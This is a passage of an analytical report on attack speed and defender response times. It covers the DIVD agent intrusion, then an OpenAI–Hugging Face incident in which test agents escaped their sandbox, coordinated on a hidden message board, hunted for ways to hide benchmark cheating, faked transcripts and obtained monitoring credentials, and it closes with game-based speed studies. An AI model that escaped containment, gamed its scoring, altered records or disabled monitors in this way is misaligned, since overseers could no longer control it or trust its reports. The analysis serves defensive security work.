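DIVD took about 24 times as long as the rule allows. The middle row is only an approximate match, because preparing a response involves decisions as well as investigation, but it still shows where most of the time went. DIVD would have finished only 18 minutes sooner if it had detected the intruder within one minute, but it would have finished after nine and a half hours if it had prepared its first response in ten minutes.

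(News reports disagree on the dates. Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, has DIVD noticing the attack on 24 September, but the case list of DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident team, shows that it opened a case on 22 September. DIVD published its first post about the attack on the 24th, which may explain the confusion.)

DIVD said that the agent gained full control of the first system "in seconds", then reached other services and copied data. Detection within a minute would have been too late to stop the initial takeover. It might have prevented some of the copying, but DIVD hasn't said when the data left.

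A person would have needed longer, perhaps minutes or hours, for the steps that took the agent seconds. But DIVD had no response ready for 19 hours, long enough for a competent person to do a lot of damage. The agent's speed would have mattered more against an organisation that could act within an hour of the first alarm.

According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), the institute's late response still stopped the attackers from getting deeper into its network, though some of the damage had already happened. The institute also credited network segmentation, which divides a network into parts so that someone who gets into one can't easily reach the rest. Segmentation was already in place when the attack began and, like the barriers in the military handbook, it adds to the time to harm.

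DIVD was also lucky in its opponent. The institute called the attack "loud and very very messy" and said the agent had spoiled one of its own attacks by starting another at the same time. The agent also wrote long comments explaining what its programs did, which helped the investigators. This must have saved some time, but not enough to bring the response close to the 71 minutes.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, lists this kind of delay, the time from detection to containment, as one of five criteria for judging whether a system is safe to use. For DIVD, that time was 28 hours. Reporting only the 19-minute detection time would make a security team look much better prepared than it was.

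### Speed against concealment

Fast agents are easier to notice. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* says that attacks by agents can leave telltale bursts of activity. A human intruder who looks at a few files an hour may resemble an ordinary employee, while an agent that runs 1,500 commands an hour is working faster than any employee could type.

Suppose a company sets an alarm to go off when any account runs more than 100 commands in an hour. A human intruder who runs 40 commands an hour never triggers it, but an agent that runs 1,500 triggers it after four minutes. The agent could slow down to stay just under the limit, but then an attack of 1,100 commands would take 11 hours instead of less than one. The alarm therefore helps the defenders even if it never goes off, because it gives them ten more hours to detect the attack some other way.

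The limit also catches legitimate work, because backup programs, administrators' scripts and the company's own AI agents run hundreds of commands an hour. Each needs an exception, and an intruder who takes over an exempt account can work quickly without standing out.

Whether an intruder should hide depends mostly on how defenders respond once they notice. If an alarm automatically cuts off the account after four minutes, the fast agent has run about 100 of its 1,100 commands, and hiding is worth the extra ten hours. If the alarm starts a response like DIVD's, the agent can finish the attack a day before anyone contains it, and slowing down would be pointless. This may be why a state-linked group would accept the noise that critics of the GTG-1002 account found implausible.

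An attacker with many targets can move fast with less concern about being detected. The ARTEX group could tolerate some victims noticing, since it had about 200 targets to try. A spy who wants to read one ministry's messages for years has to stay hidden, because detection ends the operation.

### Refusing before anyone investigates

Eurasia Review proposes countering the five-minute attack by having the system that holds the data approve or refuse each request. In its example, a German manufacturer hires a software company to organise a Japanese customer's drawings. Overnight, the software company's account reads thousands of those drawings, as it should, then requests one that belongs to someone else. An alarm based on volume would go off during the legitimate reads and might miss the single bad request. A file service with a record of which drawings the contract covers can refuse that request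 at once, without first determining whether an employee made a mistake or an intruder took over the account.

This kind of pre-authorised response protects drawings outside the contract however fast the agent works, because every request for them is refused. An intruder who took over the account could still copy all the drawings it is allowed to read within minutes, so companies would also need to limit how much one account can copy.

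Few organisations had such controls over their own agents at the start of 2026. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In it, 11% said they automatically blocked an agent that stepped outside its job. Another 38% waited for a person to approve the action, which is slow but can be just as safe, since the agent can't proceed until someone answers. Another 24% only recorded what the agent did, which leaves them in much the same position as Knight Capital with its 97 unread emails.

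## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Security software at OpenAI and Hugging Face also recorded signs of an attack, but nobody acted on them in time. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private data, although no person had told them to. OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

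The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, but it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. According to a summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company believed the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), however, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They investigated at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

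The agents' speed helped them against Hugging Face, which took more than two days to cut them off. But a security team working at a normal human pace could have stopped them much earlier if the alert had reached it. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in.

### Two clocks

Times are in UTC. Most come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, and the rest from Hugging Face's reconstruction. A cluster is a group of machines that a company manages together.

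| Date | The agents | People at the two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Leave each other messages in an internal software store and reach the internet through it | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scan OpenAI's research network | OpenAI staff investigate an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overload the software store until it fails | OpenAI finds that agents had administrator control and takes the store offline |
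| 6–7 July | Try to reach outside websites and fail | OpenAI rebuilds the store and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Reach the internet again at 00:06 and start a new message board | |
| 10 July | Find 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online | |
| 11 July | Obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and run a first command on one at 16:07 | Hugging Face's security software registers signals, but nobody responds |
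| 12 July | Have administrator access to several clusters, less than 13 hours after the first command | |
| 13 July | Copy private source code at 00:50; last recorded action at 14:14 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI asks whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Take over a research cluster at OpenAI | OpenAI gets an alert at 12:03 and starts stopping the tests at 17:37 |
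| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connects the two incidents and discloses its role |

OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face almost by accident. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the break-in.

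The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said they reached no customer content except five datasets connected with the security tests, and it found no changes to its public models and datasets. It could replace the stolen credentials but not undo the copying of private data and code. Time to harm therefore ended early on 12 July, when the agents first copied private test data, about a day after they obtained the first secrets.

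### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. That is a period of almost 108 hours, so the average pace was

17,600 / 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour

or one every 22 seconds. The pace varied a lot from day to day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by a technology consultancy, gives 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July. These come to 47 an hour, or one every 76 seconds, and 320 an hour, or one every 11 seconds. The rate on 10 July was barely higher than the 40 commands an hour that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike gave for one person at a keyboard. Yet it was on that day that an agent found the 14 credentials that made the break-in possible.

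None of these figures measures the speed of a single agent. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. If one agent had carried out all 17,600 actions, it would have acted every 22 seconds. If 700 agents had shared them equally, each would have acted about once every four hours, which is implausibly slow for software. To calculate the speed per agent, we would need to know how many were working at each moment and how much each did.

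The count of 17,600 actions is also incomplete. Hugging Face reconstructed it from logs on one outside machine that the agents used as a base, so it omits much of what they did inside OpenAI's network. In roughly the same period, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to their board, about four times the number of recovered actions. An action could be anything from a trivial check to a password theft. Most failed and led nowhere, according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026). The 22-second average is useful mainly for showing how much evidence investigators had to read.

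### Warnings that didn't lead to a stop

By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and seen that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI had detected and investigated the activity two weeks before the first command ran on a Hugging Face server, but failed in deciding to let the test continue.

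Eight days later, the store crashed and OpenAI opened a security incident. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared credentials that had helped the agents get in. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. One group of staff had seen the board in late May and another had identified it in June. The leaders therefore treated the incident as a security flaw in a piece of software, and the company restarted the tests two days later.

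In Boyd's terms, this was a failure of orientation. The responders treated one flaw as the problem and repaired it, but the agents were looking for any way out and found another. The agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt store went online.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started after 7 July and used a different flaw, so a short pause would only have delayed the problem until the next test. OpenAI would have had to suspend testing until someone understood why agents were communicating at all. The company accepts that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

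At Hugging Face, the warning failed at a different point. The company sorted its security data with a language model, which connected the signals that revealed the break-in. But it rated the alert's severity too low, and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the alert never reached the on-call team. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each of the agents' early probes looked too minor to pass on.

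The timing may have made this worse, because 11 and 12 July were a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem. OpenAI's three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also came at weekends. But OpenAI doesn't blame weekend staffing for its delays, and its on-call staff investigated the 27 June alert that day.

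### Would slower attackers have succeeded?

Hugging Face's response time was about 57.6 hours, measured from the first theft of secrets on 11 July to the last recorded action on 13 July. The last column below shows how many times slower the attackers would have had to be, taking the same steps, for Hugging Face to cut them off before each one.

| Step | Hours after the first theft | Slowdown that would have prevented it |
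|---|---|---|
| First command on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 | 5.0 times |
| Full control of one machine | 15.3 | 3.8 times |
| Credential with administrator access to several clusters | 18.1 | 3.2 times |
| Private source code copied | 44.2 | 1.3 times |

A human team would probably have been slower than that. Sam Rubin's estimate for the ten-hour intrusion that Unit 42 investigated implies that people would have needed at least eight times as long. At that pace, human attackers would have held some stolen secrets by the afternoon of 13 July but wouldn't yet have run a command. So speed seems to have mattered a great deal to how far the agents got into Hugging Face.

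That conclusion assumes Hugging Face would have cut off slower attackers at the same time. If staff found the attack because they came back to work on Monday, slower attackers would have lost. If they found it because of the amount of activity, slower attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer. Skilled people would also have made fewer pointless attempts. Tech Trenches reports that Hugging Face judged the weaknesses to be familiar ones that a capable human attacker could have found.

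The cut-off may have done less to limit the attack than the table suggests. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including every central coordinator identified, all stopped at about the start of 12 July. The researchers don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after that, well before the company intervened. If those agents had kept going, they might have copied much more by Monday.

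The timeline doesn't support the argument, made in an SC Media opinion piece, that defence at human speed has failed, because human defenders at Hugging Face never got the chance to respond at the start. A team that met the 1-10-60 rule, which allows 71 minutes in total, would have contained the attack by 05:49 on 11 July, ten hours before the first command. If the team had noticed nothing until that command, it would still have contained the attack by 17:18, more than two and a half hours before the agents took full control of a machine. Few teams meet the rule on a Saturday, but it is a target set for human responders.

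At OpenAI, slower agents would have made less difference. The company began stopping the agents on 19 July, eleven and a half days after they regained internet access, and only because they had moved on to attacking OpenAI's own systems. Slower agents would have reached that stage later, which would have delayed the alert. When an attack is detected only at a particular step, slowing the attackers gives defenders more time only after that step.

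The hours after the 12:03 alert on 19 July are the clearest case of agents outrunning people. By 14:43, the agents had read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. By 15:59, the agents had full control of a machine outside their test environment. OpenAI started stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. If the agents had worked at less than half their speed after the alert, they wouldn't have finished reading the secrets by then.

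The response continued after the tests were stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

### Numbers, persistence and shared discoveries

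Many attackers working at once can sometimes make up for being slow. Suppose finding a way into a server takes 1,000 attempts. A person who makes 40 attempts an hour needs 25 hours, and an agent ten times as fast needs two and a half. A hundred people working at the same speed as the first person need 15 minutes, if they never repeat each other's attempts. Hugging Face described the change in similar terms, listing the number of paths an attacker can test and how quickly it can replace those that fail.

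The agents shared their findings on a message board, though they also repeated each other's work, and some complained there that others were blocking them. One agent obtained Hugging Face's production credentials at 04:38 on 11 July, and the credentials were on the board 26 minutes later. Another agent then reproduced the method, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. A new arrival could start from the latest discovery instead of repeating three days of work.

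Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. For example, an agent would try to crash the program it had to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If the experiment failed, that agent had almost no chance of passing the test, but the others still learned the result. The investigators are cautious about how much this helped, because the group never found a general way to fool the scoring, and some of the joint work may have been a distraction.

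The attack happened because the agents were persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join it.

According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents had a cheat that worked for every task within four hours. They could have submitted the answers and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had got them. But the agents expected such a check, so they spent days looking for a way to hide the cheating, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Equally fast agents that stopped at the first answer that would pass would have finished about two days before the break-in.

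Shared discoveries also outlasted the agents that made them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store. The keys and code had been there for several days, so regaining access did not depend on speed. Stopping the agents without removing what they left behind makes the next attack quicker.

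### How AI helped the investigators

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events to analyse. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to noze, the models that refused were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

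Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. This is the company's own estimate, and nobody did the same work by hand for comparison. The analysis involved more than summarizing the logs. The agents had scrambled much of their data, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Hugging Face found the rest by working out how the agents had scrambled the data. The logs were also full of misleading material, such as test code that looked like malicious software.

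The faster analysis probably did little to shorten the 57.6 hours. Hugging Face recovered the logs while it was already forcing the agents out, so most of the reconstruction must have come afterwards. The analysis still mattered for containment, because stolen credentials work until someone revokes them, and the company needed to know which ones the agents had. An AI system had also helped detect the attack, but this saved no time while the alert wasn't reaching a person.

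Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem on a larger scale. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. They describe these agents as often unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, the agents under investigation had faked part of the record, so that it showed a different command from the one that had run. The investigators' AI search missed some of these cases. AI lets a few people get through evidence that would otherwise take them months, but they still have to check the most important parts.

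### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI's monitoring system now uses AI to read agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, before this rule, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. They had already confirmed that the message board was real, so they could hardly have called the alert false under the new rule.

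The rule would also have helped on 19 July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide. If the 12:03 alert had counted as severe, they should have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents finished reading the secrets. The tests could have kept running only if staff had wrongly dismissed the alert or could not shut everything down quickly. In August, OpenAI was still building tools to stop every test of a given kind at once.

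OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. With that much warning, even the 19 July response, which took five and a half hours, would have been fast enough. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part because it was unethical.

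But nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess the company's safeguards or planned fixes, because the agreed scope of their work excluded both. OpenAI also improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so it should do better on these agents than on new ones that misbehave differently. And the monitor helps only where OpenAI runs it. The company had similar monitoring before July but hadn't applied it to these tests.

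The faked transcripts are another reason for caution. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found altered commands and outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though these may be different records. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so a monitor that read it could still have caught them. Such a monitor might not catch agents that expected their reasoning to be read.

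A person still makes the decision under the 30-minute rule. OpenAI was also working on a system to end a test automatically if the people paged don't respond quickly, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. This would be a pre-authorised response like the market halts, and a mistaken stop should usually do less harm than it would have at Knight Capital, because no customers depend on an internal test. OpenAI could therefore set a low threshold for stopping a test, though frequent false alarms would delay its research and might tempt staff to raise the threshold.

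Automatic shutdown also has to work against agents that may interfere with it. The agents of July 2026 attacked whatever kept them from getting a passing score, and on 19 July they obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. If the shutdown system runs on the same network and accepts the same credentials, agents that obtain them might be able to switch it off.

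## Speed against task length when the opponent adapts

In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the software store its agents had misused, and within 47 hours the agents had found another way onto the internet. Defenders who change a network spoil some of an attacker's work. How much that helps depends on how quickly the attacker can redo the work and whether it could carry out a long plan at all.

An opponent can make changes that create extra work for the agent, and the revision interval is the time between those changes. A fast agent faces fewer changes because it finishes sooner. An agent with a long time horizon, which can complete tasks that take skilled people many hours, can handle more of the work each change adds. Speed can't fully replace a long horizon, because it does little for an agent that couldn't finish the plan even without interference.

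Games offer the cleanest evidence, because researchers can limit a player's speed or slow the game down and leave the rest alone.

### AlphaStar's bursts of speed

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. Players act simultaneously, so one who gives more orders per minute can use the same army more effectively. In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5-0 each.

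According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute and took 350 milliseconds to react. The professional StarCraft II players it faced, MaNa and TLO, averaged 390 and 678 actions a minute. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won by making better decisions, not by clicking or reacting faster.

Many players disagreed. Boing Boing summarises a critique by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who suspected the speed limit was too high. AlphaStar had learned from recordings of people, who often click needlessly. Pietikäinen thought DeepMind had raised the limit to help the program overcome this habit, and that the program then used the extra speed for superhuman bursts in battle.

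Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, measured each player's busiest five-second stretches. In their second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa's peak came from switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came during a battle that probably decided the game. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found no one who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar, which wasted no clicks, averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat 14 times.

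Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won because of its speed, though he considers this harder to prove than many critics assumed. Five days after its announcement, DeepMind added a note acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human player's. AlphaStar's average action rate was misleading because it counted quiet minutes as heavily as the few seconds that decided a battle.

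Speed alone had never been enough to win at StarCraft. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that some earlier programs could carry out tens of thousands of actions a minute. That is at least 35 times AlphaStar's average, yet none had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player.

DeepMind then built a more restricted version, which had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and usually waited about 370 milliseconds before looking again, so it could be late to notice a surprise. Even so, it reached Grandmaster, the top league, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. Rock Paper Shotgun pointed out that it still couldn't beat the very best.

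The restricted version shows how much skill can add when speed stays about the same. An early snapshot, trained only to imitate people, was better than 84% of human players. After 44 days of training against other versions of itself, its average rating had risen from about 3,700 to about 6,050.

Vinyals and colleagues also varied the action limit in smaller training runs. Lowering the limit made the program much weaker, so speed mattered. Raising it also made the program weaker, which surprised them. They suggest the faster versions focused on perfecting small battle moves instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

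All of this is weak evidence about opponents who adapt. In a live game in January 2019, MaNa beat a prototype that used the restricted camera after he found a situation in which it handled its units badly. Korzekwa attributes the loss mainly to the new camera and the prototype's shorter training. The later version played anonymously on the official server, so its opponents couldn't prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how well people could exploit its weaknesses over repeated matches.

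### Dota 2 and chess

OpenAI Five was a program that played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to nil. A lead of 33 milliseconds could decide a single fight, but it seems too small to explain winning whole games that last about 45 minutes. The program had other advantages, such as seeing all the available information at once, while a person has to click around the map.

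OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human team quit. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

Berner and colleagues also tested how far ahead the program should plan. They took an already skilled version and trained it further with different planning horizons, given by

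H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per step (0.133 seconds) and γ is a number just below 1 that sets how much the program values a reward one step later. At γ = 0.9993, H is about three minutes. Versions trained with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes won more often, although the gains shrank as the horizon grew. This horizon is the stretch of game time over which the program weighs results, which is different from METR's measure of task difficulty. Still, the test shows that planning further ahead can improve play without faster reactions.

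In chess, being faster amounts to having more time to think, and Elo ratings let us convert that time into results. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game (counting a draw as half a win) is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A common rule of thumb for chess programs is that doubling the thinking time adds 50 to 70 rating points, and less once a program has plenty of time. At 60 points per doubling, ten times as much thinking time adds about 200 points, which raises the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 76%. But a program that is 300 points stronger on equal time would score 64% with a tenth of its opponent's time.

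In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, even when Stockfish had ten times as long to think. AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but it was much better at choosing which ones to examine.

Chess probably understates the disadvantage of being slow, because the board stays the same while a player thinks. A slow player can run out of time but never has to act on an outdated position.

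### Language models against a running clock

In most video games the situation changes while a player thinks, and this is a serious problem for language models. *VideoGameBench* (2025) found that by the time a model had chosen an action, the game had often changed so much that the action no longer made sense.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, measured how much of the problem is speed. They built 100 small games that they could run at normal speed, slow down or pause while the model was thinking. In one of them, the player types a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. At its highest reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had these pass rates:

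| Speed of the game | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

Slowing a game by a factor of 16 has nearly the same effect as making the model answer 16 times faster, so Astra would do much better in these games if it answered faster. Speed would help it because it was already good at the tasks. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B passed only 1% of them even in versions that didn't require quick reactions, so faster answers would hardly have helped it.

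Higher reasoning effort also made little difference unless Astra had time to use it. Compared with low effort, its highest effort added one percentage point at normal speed, 15 points when the game ran 64 times slower and 17 points when the game was paused.

People are faster than AI agents in games like these. One of the researchers, who hadn't seen the games before, solved 9 of 20 in an average of 2.2 minutes each. Astra took 7.2 minutes per attempt and passed far fewer. This is only one person and a small sample, but in *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with 27 participants. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the AI agents took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People completed 72.0% of the game tasks, compared with 31.7% for the best agent.

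On web tasks, such as winning an auction or booking a cinema seat before someone else took it, the result was reversed. GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2% of them and people 7.3%, although people acted more often. Tang and colleagues think the agents understood the detailed instructions sooner, while people needed more time to work out unfamiliar rules.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, compared a slow model with a fast one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond, and Jev, a model that only chooses between given options, took about half a second. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six. When they kept running, GPT-6.1-sol scored an average of 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51. But other fast models did badly. One that answered in 0.41 seconds scored 1.65, hardly better than GPT-6.1-sol.

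The slow model helped before the game rather than during it. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections and write short instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's score rose to 24.19, with no help from the slow model during play. Astra did something similar when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write code. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key on the screen and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Writing code raised Astra's pass rate at normal speed from 9% to 31%. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an agent that combined quick reactions with slower planning also outperformed agents that used only one of them, as tasks became harder and time shorter.

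An agent that takes ten seconds per action can't keep up with a moving keyboard, but it is far quicker than a security team that changes passwords once a day. The pass rates above are therefore weak evidence about contests that last hours. The games also change by fixed rules, whereas a security team can study what an intruder has done and choose the change that will hinder the intruder most.

### A 40-hour plan under revision

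This invented example shows how speed, task length and the revision interval interact. An attacker's plan needs 40 hours of skilled human work. Each time the defenders revise their network, they destroy two hours of the attacker's progress. The attacker works around the clock, in shifts if it is a human team.

Suppose the attackers work at human speed and the defenders make a revision every eight hours. In each interval, the attackers do eight hours of work and lose two, so they gain six. After 48 hours and six revisions, they have 36 hours of progress. They need four more hours and finish at hour 52, before the seventh revision. Twelve of those 52 hours went to replacing lost progress.

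An agent that works 20 times as fast finishes the 40 hours of work in two hours, six hours before the first revision, so it loses nothing.

Now suppose the defenders make a revision every ten minutes. In that time, the fast agent does 20 × 1/6 = 3.33 hours of work, then loses 2 to the revision, for a net gain of 1.33. After 28 revisions, it has 37.33 hours of progress and needs another 2.67, which takes eight minutes. It finishes in 4 hours and 48 minutes, after doing 40 + (28 × 2) = 96 hours of work.

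More generally, let W be the work the plan needs, c the work lost at each revision, and q the work the attacker does between revisions (its speed multiplied by the revision interval). The number of revisions it meets, n, is the smallest whole number for which

n(q − c) + q ≥ W

and the total work is W + cn. If q is no greater than c, the attacker loses progress as fast as it makes it, and can't finish a plan that is too long for a single interval.

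| Attacker's speed | Revision every 8 hours | Revision every hour | Revision every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 52 hours of work in 52 hours | Never finishes | Never finishes |
| 4 times human speed | 42 hours of work in 10.5 hours | 76 hours of work in 19 hours | Never finishes |
| 20 times human speed | 40 hours of work in 2 hours | 44 hours of work in 2.2 hours | 96 hours of work in 4.8 hours |

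A faster agent needs less work to complete a contested plan, but that work increases again if the defenders also speed up. If they make revisions every 24 minutes instead of every eight hours, 20 times as often, the fast agent needs 52 hours of work, the same as the human team. It does that work in 2.6 hours, so defenders who need a day to find and remove the agent will still be too late. If they make revisions at least every six minutes, the agent never finishes.

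Few defenders could make a revision every ten minutes by hand, since that means 144 a day. They would have to automate the changes, for example with passwords that expire on a schedule, and each change could disrupt their own staff.

The agent must also be capable of that much work. In terms of the agent's 50% time horizon, h, METR's success curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is again the task length and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, for simplicity, the example gives these chances of success:

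| Contest | Total work | Agent with a 40-hour horizon | Agent with a 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, revision every 8 hours | 52 hours | 43% | 7% |
| 20 times human speed, revision every 8 hours | 40 hours | 50% | 9% |
| 20 times human speed, revision every 10 minutes | 96 hours | 29% | 4% |

Making the agent with a four-hour horizon 20 times faster adds only about two percentage points. Extending its horizon to 40 hours at the same speed would add 36 points.

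The main objection is that a fast agent can try again. At two hours per attempt, the agent with the four-hour horizon could make four attempts before the first revision. If each had an independent 9% chance, at least one would succeed about 32% of the time. That is a much bigger gain than two points, but the attempts probably wouldn't be independent. A model can fail the same task every time, as GPT-5 did on many tasks near its horizon. A failed attempt can also alert the defenders.

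The 96-hour figure may also overstate the difficulty. If each revision only forces the agent to steal a new password in the same way as before, the agent repeats a short task 28 times, which is less demanding than a single 96-hour task. The figure is more realistic, and may be too low, if each revision makes the agent rethink the rest of the plan.

The example also assumes that every revision does the same limited damage. If each revision instead destroys all the attacker's progress, for instance because the defenders rebuild every machine from a clean copy, the attacker has to finish in the interval between two revisions. With a revision every eight hours, the fast agent finishes with six hours to spare, while the human team, however skilled, never finishes.

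### When speed matters more

The case for speed is strongest when actions are simple and time is short. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025), language models played the fighting game Street Fighter against each other, and agents that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. The game has limited strategic depth, so small models with good instructions did well if they were quick enough. Races between trading firms are an even clearer case because their programs only have to send a prepared order.

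A slow player also gets fewer moves. *OmniGameArena* (2026) counted each model's thinking time against the game clock in matches between models. Each player took only about 18 actions a game, compared with a limit of about 42 when thinking time didn't count, and many matches ended in low-scoring draws.

Some long plans expose the attacker to the defenders only briefly, because most of the work can be done where the defenders can't interfere. Suppose 38 of the 40 hours in the example go into studying a copy of the target's software on the attacker's own computers. Changes to the target's passwords don't affect that work. Only the last two hours of work happen on the defended network, and at 20 times human speed they take six minutes. The attacker must still be able to do the first 38 hours of work, but it can take as long as it likes. This is roughly what happened when GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions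 for Jev.

Defenders can reduce that advantage by changing what an attacker would study in advance, such as the layout of the network or the software it runs. The attacker then arrives with some of its preparation out of date and has to redo that part under time pressure.

### When task length matters more

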